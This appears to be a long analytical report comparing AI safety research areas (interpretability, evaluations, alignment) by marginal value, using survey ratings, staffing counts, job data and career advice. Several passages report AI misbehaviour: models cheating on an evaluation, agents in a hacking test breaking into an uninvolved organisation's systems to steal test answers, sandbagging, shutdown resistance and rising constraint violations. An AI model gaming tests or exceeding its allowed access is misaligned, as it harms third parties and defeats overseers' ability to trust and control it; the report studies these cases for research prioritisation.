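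Several readers also offered simpler reasons for the field's popularity. Interpretability projects are easier to define and give quicker feedback than most alignment research, and they teach skills that lead to well-paid jobs in machine learning. A different side effect of training interpretability researchers may therefore be that some later become capabilities engineers at AI companies. Evaluation and alignment jobs that involve similar programming carry the same risk.

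So far, interpretability seems to have directly sped up AI progress only a little. But the risk will probably grow if the research succeeds, since a tool that can find the cause of a dishonest answer may also find the cause of a wrong one. For this reason, Soares argued on the EA Forum that researchers might eventually have to keep some findings private. He would be much more enthusiastic about a network of researchers who promised not to use what they learned to advance AI.

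Alignment training has a clearer record of making AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences guide a model's training, helped turn language models into products that follow instructions. plex quotes the argument that ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so quickly if it had been unhelpful. One of plex's critics thought AI companies found this training far more attractive than interpretability.

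Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how closely safety and capability go together. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This single score explained about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' order on it matched their order on various safety benchmarks, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order:

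| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
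| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A company can improve its score on the first four benchmarks by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also think many methods for scalable oversight are really ways to improve general capability. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks, so a better score on those is less likely to reflect a gain in general capability.

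These correlations don't show that a safety method makes AI more capable. A method could improve a model's ETHICS score and nothing else, even though larger models usually score higher. The direct test is to measure a model's safety and general capabilities before and after applying the method. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, gives some reason for optimism because it found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

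The correlations also depend on how a benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' usual scores on it correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. Someone could therefore label the same benchmark a test of capability or of something largely separate from it, depending on which score they used.

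Small samples can mislead too. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing to complete harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. They call all their analyses exploratory, but the change is a good reason not to reject a project over a correlation from a handful of models.

### False reassurance

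A safety result can do harm if people drop other precautions because of it. Suppose companies develop 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous, and close monitoring would make half of the dangerous ones harmless. If companies monitor every model and run no test, 50 do harm. Now suppose companies hold back every model that fails a test but stop monitoring the models that pass.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous models, monitoring would make half of them harmless, and companies stop monitoring any model that passes a safety test. Without a test, 50 models would do harm. A test that detects 70 of the dangerous models reduces that number to 30, but a test that detects only 20 raises it to 80. In this example, a test does harm if it detects a smaller share of dangerous models than monitoring would have made harmless. If companies kept monitoring every model that passed, only 40 would do harm even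 with the weaker test.

A rising safety score can mislead for a similar reason. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examined models that plan the actions of robots. A model's safety rate, the share of its plans that are both workable and safe, can rise simply because more of its plans work. If the share of workable plans doubles from 40% to 80%, and half of them are safe in both cases, the safety rate doubles from 20% to 40%. But the workable plans are no more likely to be safe, and the model now produces twice as many that are dangerous. Among the 18 open models in the study, the tendency to plan safely improved only about a sixth as fast as the ability to make workable plans.

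Old results also stop being reassuring when a company releases a new model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct became less common in five families and more common in four, including increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

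Critics of outside evaluations think they reassure people beyond the effect of individual scores. According to the 2026 critique that called for developers to prove their work safe, evaluators move the burden of proof to the public. One reader replied that companies in common-law countries are free to develop AI until legislators restrict it, so the public already had the burden of proof and evaluators only make it easier to meet.

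This reply is right about the law, but evaluations can still affect how much people demand from companies. Another reader worried about telling someone unfamiliar with AI that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe. Even if true, the statement may leave that person less concerned about later models. Evaluators can reduce this risk by saying how long a result will remain useful and which dangers they didn't test. The burden shifts most when a company or politician treats a narrow test as general permission to continue.

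The same critic questions whether evaluators are independent of the companies that give them access. METR's chief executive said in an interview that none of its work until then had provided meaningful oversight, partly because its confidentiality agreements gave it no formal permission to raise concerns. The critic also reports that people at evaluation groups feared losing access if they criticised companies publicly.

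Staff also often move between the evaluators and the companies. METR's chief executive had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and several leaders of the UK AI Security Institute came from the same companies. The critic worries mainly that evaluators as a group share the companies' assumptions, have friends there and may want to work there later. They could overlook the same dangers the companies do, which would make their tests a poor check on the companies' own.

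One reader compared this with financial regulation, where agencies hire from banks because few other people understand the industry. He thought it fairer to judge evaluators by their decisions than by whom they knew. The critic replied that people often hide the reasons for their decisions, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. Both points have some merit, but evaluators' decisions are better evidence than their connections when there are enough decisions to examine.

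Evaluators have published results that embarrass companies. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own, and reported that it could not get a figure and that the model had cheated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that the 91 pages they published quickly caused alarm on social media. OpenAI had chosen to give them access, so the case shows that depending on a company for access doesn't always stop evaluators from publishing embarrassing results, but it doesn't show how often it does.

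Interpretability can also reassure people too much, especially if a plausible account of a model's internal reasoning seems more trustworthy than a record of its behaviour. The harm is limited at present because few companies rely mainly on such accounts. The risk is worse when alignment training teaches a model to recognise tests, because the results of the next test will be misleading too.

A broader version of this worry is that safety teams at AI companies make their employers look safer more than they make them safer. Defenders answer that people building powerful technology plan better when they spend time with colleagues who worry about it. One possible test is whether the team has ever persuaded its company to do something expensive.

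### Preventing accidents that would have been warnings

Accidents serve as warning signs, so someone who prevents them may replace safety effort that they would have prompted. This argument was published in September 2026, together with the argument that companies would pay for commercially useful safety work anyway. It compares public concern to a thermostat. Visible accidents make companies and governments put more effort into safety, which leads to fewer accidents. Concern then falls, and so does the effort.

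To show that preventing accidents could actually be harmful, the argument needs three more premises:

- AI systems can't yet take over the world, so people would survive today's accidents and could learn from them.
- More capable systems could take over, and by then inadequate safety would lead to a catastrophe instead of a warning.
- Safety will probably be inadequate at that point unless a large accident first leads to something like an international treaty.

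If all three are true, making current models behave better could remove the warnings that people need. The same reasoning applies to AI control, meaning measures to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Under this argument, companies would ideally keep such measures ready but not install them until a model could take over without them. Evaluations look better because they can reveal problems without an accident, though they also allow companies to fix those problems before anyone outside notices. Ambitious alignment research that only helps with later systems suppresses few warnings.

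The author thinks the harm would usually be small. Small accidents may lead companies to introduce safeguards that prevent larger ones, so leaving a fault alone doesn't guarantee a larger warning later. Nobody knows exactly when AI systems could take over, so it is also risky to delay a safeguard until it is needed.

The most doubtful premise is that an accident will produce the right response. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no warning will lead to adequate action. Past warnings suggest that governments need compatible interests and a solution they can use quickly, as well as a warning. Even strong evidence may not persuade sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting study by Philip Tetlock in which the most influential possible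 finding, an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to only 1%.

The value of preventing an AI accident depends heavily on how people would have responded to it. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a serious accident has a one-in-ten chance of prompting laws that halve that risk. The accident would then lower the expected risk by 0.5 percentage points. A training method that prevents the accident is still worthwhile if it lowers the later risk by more than that, even before counting the people the accident would have hurt. If the chance of such laws is one in a hundred, the method only has to lower the later risk by more than 0.05 points. So it matters a great deal whether repairs to current models will also work on later ones.

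The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about it was new. METR had described the cheating a month earlier, but the real break-in had a much larger effect. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter, reports that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress cited the incident when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

Some of the response to the incident was not clearly useful. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the incident is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. More than 40 companies and other organisations formed an alliance to share open security tools, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort.

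The incident also happened despite years of safety work, so warnings don't seem scarce enough to justify letting accidents happen. Someone who wants more action can publicise existing warnings or prepare a law for the next one. Nobody can choose the size of the next accident, and allowing accidents would certainly harm strangers for the sake of a political response that may never come.

### Accidents during testing

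Some tests for dangerous capabilities require a model to attempt something dangerous, and the attempt can affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, AI models broke into an uninvolved organisation's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models carrying out such a break-in from start to finish on their own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), the models took tens of thousands of automated actions to try to steal the answers to the test.

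Anthropic's models had also reached real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In both cases the companies were running the tests themselves, but outside evaluators who run similar tests with less money for security could make the same mistake.

Hugging Face bore some of the harm from a test it had not agreed to. Platformer reports that it couldn't defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models and had to use Chinese ones, because the American government had made the two companies limit their models' hacking abilities. Companies can enforce such limits through training or with detectors like Google's probes, so alignment and interpretability work can also do harm by blocking people defending their own systems.

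The safeguards that followed mostly involved testing and oversight. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour that had caused its incidents, and OpenAI brought in outside assessors. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* proposes that external auditors watch all internal use of new models, and that companies log everything untested models do and always report incidents this serious. Reporting was especially weak. Hugging Face was attacked on 11 July and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not announce its role until 21 July. California, New York and Illinois have laws on reporting critical safety incidents, but the research group LawAI found it far from clear that they covered this incident.

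The risk of accidents also lowers the value of repeating a test. A second group that runs the same hacking evaluation on the same model may learn almost nothing new, but it adds another chance of an escape. A high replacement share therefore reduces the benefit without reducing this part of h. If each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident, there is about a 10% chance of at least one accident over 100 runs. If better isolation cuts the chance per run to one in 100,000, the total falls to about 0.1%.

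Interpretability researchers rarely face this risk, because they can study recorded activations without giving a model access to anything. Alignment researchers face it when they train deliberately faulty models or let agents run experiments. An extra person could reduce the risk in all three areas by adding better isolation and logging to a shared tool. This would probably help universities and smaller evaluation groups most, since the largest companies now have strong reasons to build their own tools.

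## What do expert surveys and staffing figures say about priorities?

The worked examples so far use invented numbers, because nobody has measured how likely most safety projects are to succeed or how much of their benefit others would have produced anyway. The nearest substitutes are experts' opinions about which areas deserve more money and counts of the people working in each area.

### Ratings from 53 experts

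O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers the team used as examples of technical safety research areas, to rate those areas. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 replied, or about one in ten. Roughly half of those who described their jobs were academics, and 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science.

The team divided the field into 105 areas, in 20 categories. Each respondent chose the categories closest to their expertise, then answered the two questions described earlier, about each area's importance and how much an extra $10 million would achieve there in two years (its tractability). Answers ran from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The team multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25. It left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, so the ranking covers 76.

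| Area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Mechanistic understanding of how language models reason | 12 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
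| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 47 | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model's answers to match the information it holds internally, as in the stolen diamond example. In iterated distillation and amplification, people use an AI system to split a hard task into parts they can check, train a stronger system on the results, and repeat with the stronger system.

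Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Six of the top ten areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and all nine areas with "evaluation" or "evaluating" in their names are in the top 25. O'Brien and colleagues recommend near-term funding for independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight, and test environments for groups of AI agents. Some respondents also wrote that evaluators urgently need better automation and tooling. These comments directly support building evaluation tools, but they come from people who chose to comment on evaluation research.

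Scores within interpretability varied much more. Feature and circuit analysis, which looks for individual concepts inside a model and the connections between them, scored only 10.86 and came 60th. Respondents disagreed strongly about its importance but mostly agreed about validating and applying existing methods. This fits the later evidence that checking is scarcer than new methods in interpretability.

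Scores for alignment research varied just as much. Studying misalignment in model organisms (deliberately faulty models) scored 15.70. The five areas under scalable oversight ranked between 32nd and 69th, with scores from 14.35 for debate down to 8.68 for training a model on feedback from another AI system.

### How much weight the ranking can bear

Some of the highest rankings depend on very few people. Only three people rated the second-ranked area, evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their average for importance was 4.67, which means two answered 5 and one answered 4. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the average would be 4.00 and the area's score would be 17.33. The area would fall from 2nd to 14th, behind both interpretability areas in the table. With 16 raters, the same change would lower the average by only 0.125, instead of 0.67.

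A missing answer can affect the ranking as much as a changed one. Four people rated the tractability of understanding how models reason, but only three rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had rated its importance at 3, the area's score would be 15.75 and it would fall from 12th to 21st.

Evaluation areas with more raters also scored well. Work on detecting abilities that earlier tests had missed scored 18.59 and came 6th, with 16 raters. Evaluation methods and metrics scored 17.40, with 14 ratings for importance and 15 for tractability. Both areas were among the five with the most agreement. No interpretability area had more than eight raters, so interpretability's position is less certain.

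Different people rated different areas, and interpretability researchers might be harsher judges than evaluation researchers. Adding more raters would not fix this. If the people who rated the validation of interpretability methods scored it half a point too low on both questions, its corrected score would be 21.94, the highest in the survey. Nobody can check this from the published averages. A better comparison would have the same people rate all three kinds of work, including some who do none of them.

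Respondents may also have favoured their own fields. All but one of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a strong sign that good opportunities exist. But people tend to work on problems they consider important and solvable, so these high ratings are unsurprising. The survey was anonymous, and the team could not test for this bias. They suggest that future surveys record each respondent's expertise and include it in the analysis.

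The scores also don't measure how much each area would reduce risk. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks scored 1.6 times as high as iterated distillation and amplification, but the evaluations could be ten times as valuable, or less valuable. A respondent could strongly agree that two areas would "significantly" reduce risk even if one would prevent ten times as much harm as the other. The threshold for severe harm was also fairly low, so an area that might prevent a large industrial accident could get the same score of 5 as one that might prevent human extinction.

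The two-year limit favours evaluations, because a team can often build a test and show it works within that time. O'Brien and colleagues put eliciting latent knowledge and iterated distillation and amplification on a separate list of long-term opportunities for this reason. Respondents considered eliciting latent knowledge slightly more important than evaluation methods and metrics, at 4.25 against 4.14. It ranks lower only because they rated it less tractable, at 3.25 against 4.20. If more money and time raised its tractability to 4.20, its score would be 17.85, slightly above that of evaluation methods.

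The survey's main limitation for judging marginal value is that it did not ask how neglected each area was or whether others would otherwise supply the money or staff. O'Brien and colleagues still conclude that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured this group of areas wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of money for talented staff. Their answers suggest evaluators could use more money, but companies or governments might have provided it later anyway.

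O'Brien and colleagues discuss replacement in one case, "sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Developers might benefit from a misleadingly low score if it helped them satisfy a regulator, so they could have too little reason to look for sandbagging. This is a good argument for a low replacement share, although Anthropic had already done some work on the problem.

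The answers are also old for such a fast-moving field, since they predate the incidents of 2026 and AI agents that could do much alignment research. Auditing and evaluations of automated AI research got too few ratings to be ranked, although OpenAI now ties some of its safeguards to those evaluations. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the list of 105.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a more recent statement published in July 2026, has separate sections on evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and secure infrastructure for evaluations. However, a list of priorities does not show which of them should get the next dollar. O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey partly because overviews of this kind, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus, did not rank research areas.

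### How many people work in each area

A September 2025 count of AI safety organisations listed 68 active technical groups with about 620 full-time staff, roughly double the estimate of 300 for 2022. The compiler searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. The entries add up to 122 people in interpretability and 100 in evaluations.

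The difference between those totals means very little, because the count puts each organisation in a single category. It counts 40 people at Anthropic, all under interpretability, although the company also has alignment and testing teams. Transluce's 15 people are under interpretability too, although it builds evaluation software and assesses OpenAI's tests. Moving Transluce alone to evaluations would make that the larger field, with 115 people compared with 107 in interpretability.

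The count has other errors. One organisation appears twice, with different staff numbers. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic research group, estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the count. They also pointed out that many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and that the count omitted many Chinese groups. The true total is therefore probably well above 620.

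Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts people by research agenda instead of by employer, which avoids the problem with Anthropic and Transluce. Its team spent only about two hours on each entry, and many of the estimates are very wide:

| Agenda | Kind of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Improving current models through training | Alignment | More than 500 |
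| Reverse engineering neural networks | Interpretability | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | Interpretability | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Interpretability | 30–60 |
| Extracting what a model knows but does not say | Interpretability | 20–40 |
| Supervising stronger models with weaker ones | Alignment | 2–20 |
| Theory of how AI systems form concepts | Alignment | 1–10 |

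The first figure covers staff at AI companies who train models after their initial training on text, and Arb Research calls it true only "in some sense". Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can work on several agendas. Neel Nanda, for example, appears under five of the 14 interpretability agendas. Those 14 add up to between 384 and 934 full-time staff, much more than the number of separate people.

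The number of papers is another rough measure of activity. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 183 evaluation papers in 12 categories, compared with about 200 papers and posts under interpretability. The largest evaluation category, with 57 papers, covers attacks on current models and attempts to make them misbehave. Another 34 are about general methods for testing what models can do or tend to do. Only six are about weapons of mass destruction and three about self-replication.

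Those low numbers are weak evidence of neglect. According to its *Methodology* page, the review covers the year to 30 November 2025, mostly uses published papers and posts, and leaves out work on misuse and general capability evaluations. Tests for dangerous weapons are also among the least likely to be published, since detailed results could help an attacker. Arb Research notes that OpenAI now publishes much of its safety work in the reports it releases with new models, so a count of papers will miss some of what companies do.

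The paper counts are also a poor guide to growth. The 2025 review has about 800 links, up from about 300 a year earlier, but the team says this is partly because it searched harder, and estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. The team used language models to sort papers and checked the results by hand, but some errors remained. A researcher at AE Studio, one of the groups in the review, reported that the titles of all three of its papers appeared to be invented, although the links were correct.

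Figures for money are harder to find than figures for people, and according to *Methodology*, the review does not collect them. O'Brien and colleagues give two from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It had awarded $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and it planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, or about $1.9 million per area. This funder was therefore not neglecting work on measuring what agents can do.

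Philanthropic grants are also only part of the total, because AI companies fund much of the work themselves. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, which leaves a lot of room for expansion. If a company with 5,000 employees moved another 1% of them into evaluations, it would add 50 people, half the total for the whole area in the September 2025 count.

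### What the counts imply about neglectedness

If returns are logarithmic and the two areas are equally important and tractable, Arb Research's staffing ranges imply that another person working on extracting hidden knowledge would add 2.5 to 10 times as much as another person reverse engineering networks. The range is wide because both staffing estimates are very uncertain, and it does not include uncertainty about importance or tractability.

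The survey gives a reason for caution about the smaller area, eliciting latent knowledge. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 25 people for two years. That would increase the area's staff by roughly 60–125%, but the number of people reverse engineering networks by only 12–25%. Yet respondents gave eliciting latent knowledge an average tractability of 3.25, only slightly above neutral. They apparently doubted that even doubling its staff would bring measurable progress in two years, which suggests that the area is small partly because the problem is hard.

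The two areas do not match exactly, since much of the work Arb Research counts is on practical methods and the original problem is more theoretical. The respondents also did not have these staffing figures. But the example shows why it would be wrong to divide each survey score by the number of people in the area. The fixed $10 million already partly accounts for crowding, so dividing would partly count it twice.

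The staffing figures are most informative about alignment research, because the label covers both very crowded and very small areas. One more person adds less than 0.2% to the staff improving current models, but 5–50% to the staff studying how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. The low figure for current models fits the argument that companies will pay for that work anyway. A funder who avoided alignment research because it already has hundreds of people would overlook its small areas.

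However, headcount is becoming a worse measure of effort, because AI agents can now outperform human researchers on some problems, such as supervising stronger models with weaker ones. None of these counts includes agents. For someone who mainly runs experiments, an area with 20 people and thousands of agents might be more crowded than one with 100 people and few agents. Figures for the computing power used in each area would help, but companies rarely publish them.

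Experts rated evaluations highly in early 2025, but the area already had many people and papers, and companies have since become more willing to pay for it. The survey is therefore better evidence that evaluations are important than that another evaluator would add a lot. A high rating can also become outdated if funders act on it and fill the gap.

An area's growth matters if a person or funder cannot enter it immediately. Based on the September 2025 count, technical staff appears to have grown by 21% a year. At that rate, the field would be 46% larger after two years, and with logarithmic returns an extra person would then add about a third less than one would today. Growth probably differs widely between areas, since the incidents of 2026 gave companies and governments much more reason to hire evaluators than theorists.

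## How should someone entering the field choose between them?

Survey ratings and staffing figures can help estimate what a typical extra person would add to an area, but someone choosing a job needs to know what they would add themselves, which can be very different. Two people can agree that evaluations are the field's best use of another engineer and both be right to work on something else.

### When personal fit outweighs the area

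Personal fit is probably the main influence on how much good someone does in any of these roles, according to the 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research*. Personal fit means how productive a person is likely to be in an area compared with others who might do the work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical person's year of work is worth 2 units in evaluation tooling and 1 unit in interpretability. One researcher would be a typical tool builder, but in interpretability she is three times as productive as a typical person.

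| | Evaluation tooling | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a typical person's year | 2 | 1 |
| Her productivity compared with a typical person | 1 | 3 |
| Value of her year | 2 | 3 |
| What she adds if a typical person would otherwise take the post | 0 | 2 |

Her year is worth 50% more in interpretability than in building tools, even though a typical person's year in interpretability is worth half as much. If each employer would otherwise have hired a typical candidate, she adds nothing by building tools. The last row leaves out the work the other candidate would do instead. If that work is worth 0.5, both figures rise by 0.5 and interpretability stays ahead.

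The area that fits someone best isn't always the one where they would do the most good. If she were only 1.5 times as productive in interpretability, her year there would be worth 1.5, and she should build tools. Even a threefold advantage would be too small if work in the other area were five times as valuable. People entering a field also have little evidence about how productive they will be in it.

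Productivity also depends on supervision. MATS Research, part of the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that a shortage of senior supervisors is a major bottleneck for technical organisations, since each can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers. A newcomer may therefore achieve more with a good mentor in their second-choice area than alone in their first choice.

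Access to models and computing power matters too. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that anyone could have done his team's investigation of shutdown resistance using openly available models. Other work has to happen inside a company. MATS Research gives the example of building safety measures into a commercial model, where engineers must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions.

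The choice also depends on who would otherwise take the post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, it projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete such fellowships in 2026, three to four times the 620 technical staff in the September 2025 count (which was probably too low). The next candidate for a junior research post is therefore likely to be nearly as good. But many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a strong applicant doesn't always displace anyone. Senior researchers and research managers are much harder to replace.

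### The job market in late 2026

Job listings from May 2026 give little support to a forum post's claim that year that evaluations were taking over AI safety hiring. The listings come from AI Safety Careers, a job tracker run by the post's own author. Its *AI Red Teaming Jobs* page, which also covers evaluations, had six open roles, compared with 237 on its *AI Safety Jobs* page and 157 on its *AI Compliance Jobs* page. Six is certainly too low, because the tracker put a METR job running cloud infrastructure for evaluation tools under general AI safety.

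Hannay (2026) runs a different job board, which collects vacancies every day from 94 companies. In August he published how long 500 roles had stayed open:

| Kind of role | Median days open |
|---|---|
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 19 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 41 |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 47 |
| Red teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and safeguards | 52 |
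| Human data and annotation | 74 |

Evaluation roles stayed open only six days longer than alignment and interpretability roles, so companies don't seem to find evaluators much harder to hire. Hannay thinks most post-training jobs go to people the employer already had in mind. That would explain why those roles stayed open for 19 days, but so would a large number of good applicants. His data don't show whether a role was filled or withdrawn. Only 34% of the 623 roles open at the time listed a salary, and the median range was $210,000 to $325,000.

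None of these figures shows how the number of evaluation vacancies has changed, but there is fairly good indirect evidence that it has grown. According to MATS Research, AI companies mostly use their own engineers to put safety methods into products, but they will consider outsiders with specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, for safety research. Since August, companies have also given outside evaluators access and promised to hire auditors, and both groups need staff.

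All three kinds of work have employers. According to Arb Research, Google DeepMind has separate teams for interpretability, for overseeing more capable models, and for evaluations and threat models. Some jobs combine several tasks. One listed on the *Opportunities Board* in September 2026 involved attacking advanced models and helping build evaluation infrastructure.

In an analysis of 3,654 postings on 80,000 Hours' job board from the three years to March 2026, research was the skill employers wanted most often. It appeared in 43% of postings, and software engineering appeared in 21%. AI companies most often wanted information security, which appeared in almost half of their roles. The UK AI Security Institute posted 215 jobs, more than all the other public institutions in the analysis combined.

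Few of these jobs suit beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles, including management posts such as director. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, which covers 2023 to early 2025, found that most roles were for people with one to nine years' experience. Among the few roles in the June count that stated a minimum, the median was four years, which is consistent with that range.

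Coding agents will probably make it harder still for beginners. The people MATS Research interviewed said that experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly, while junior ones often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. They expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Most technical organisations want "iterators", who can run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, but a majority expect "connectors", who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. MATS says it has not formally checked how well the 2024 version of its report held up.

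Some of the demand is for people who aren't researchers. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way to improve field-building is to find more "amplifiers", people who manage projects and help researchers get more done.

### Why a vacancy is not a measure of marginal value

A vacancy shows that an employer wants to pay for some work, but not how much the work reduces risk or who would do it otherwise. A company with 50 openings for evaluators may receive enough good applications, in which case one more applicant adds little. A nonprofit with no openings might benefit much more from an extra person but have nobody to supervise one. Even a post that has been open for months is hard to interpret, because the employer might be unable to find people with the right skills or might be very selective.

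A list of useful projects that nobody has time for is better evidence of where an extra person would help than the number of vacancies. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview on the EA Forum that METR had about 30 potentially high-value projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing the list would take roughly four to eight years. The last projects on it are probably worth less than the first, and other groups may do some of them. Still, it is useful for an applicant to ask which project would start sooner if they joined.

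### What experienced people advise

Nanda leads an interpretability team, so his warning about the popularity of such work goes against his own interest. He told 80,000 Hours that interpretability is "an enormous nerd snipe", a problem so fascinating that technical people find it hard to resist. It also takes little computing power to start and produces striking demonstrations. He thinks this attracts some people who would not otherwise work on safety, but also leads the field to allocate its people badly.

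He is still enthusiastic about probes and about finding out why a model did something suspicious. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team chooses its work by listing what might help advanced AI go well, narrowing the list to what seems essential, and then picking the problems that interpretability researchers are better placed than others to solve. Someone choosing a first job can narrow their options in the same way, based on their own skills.

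Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck. He joined interpretability when it was tiny, and in a fast-growing field people can soon become some of the most experienced researchers. A newcomer can't repeat this in interpretability, which now has hundreds of researchers, but might in a newer speciality such as measuring evaluation awareness.

The 80,000 Hours career guide suggests some tests of fit. Google DeepMind's safety team was probably interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to meet anyone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. These tests were more informative before AI agents could write much of the code, so someone who uses an agent today should also check whether they can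 explain and correct its code.

MATS Research recommends building a record with someone whose judgement employers trust. Hiring managers learn little from ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", but they weigh heavily the opinion of a known safety researcher who has worked with the candidate. MATS has an interest in this advice, since it promotes itself partly on providing such mentors. The reasoning is still sound, because a bad hire is a serious problem for an organisation with little time for supervision.

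Todd adds that people should not all plan for the same future. He describes three scenarios, from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A new graduate has little influence today and may gain more by building skills, while a senior official may be at their most influential now. He recommends skills that become more useful as AI improves, such as checking its work and making judgements in messy situations.

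### Daniel Tan's six months

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024) describes discovering that a research area was a poor fit. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. Tan became convinced that sparse autoencoders would make this possible for whole language models, and spent six months on the field, including the training phase of Nanda's stream at MATS.

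His results were disappointing. He tried to extend a method for tracing connections between features, and concluded that existing autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about those connections. He also looked for the parts of a small Google model that make it refuse requests, and found little of interest. He came to think that the inside of a model is far messier than the field's theories suggest.

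Tan gives several personal reasons for his slow progress, including a lack of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and what he calls mediocre research taste. The biggest was a lack of motivation. He wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, but didn't enjoy improving the mathematical methods that might one day reveal them. He most enjoyed finding flaws in other people's interpretability research.

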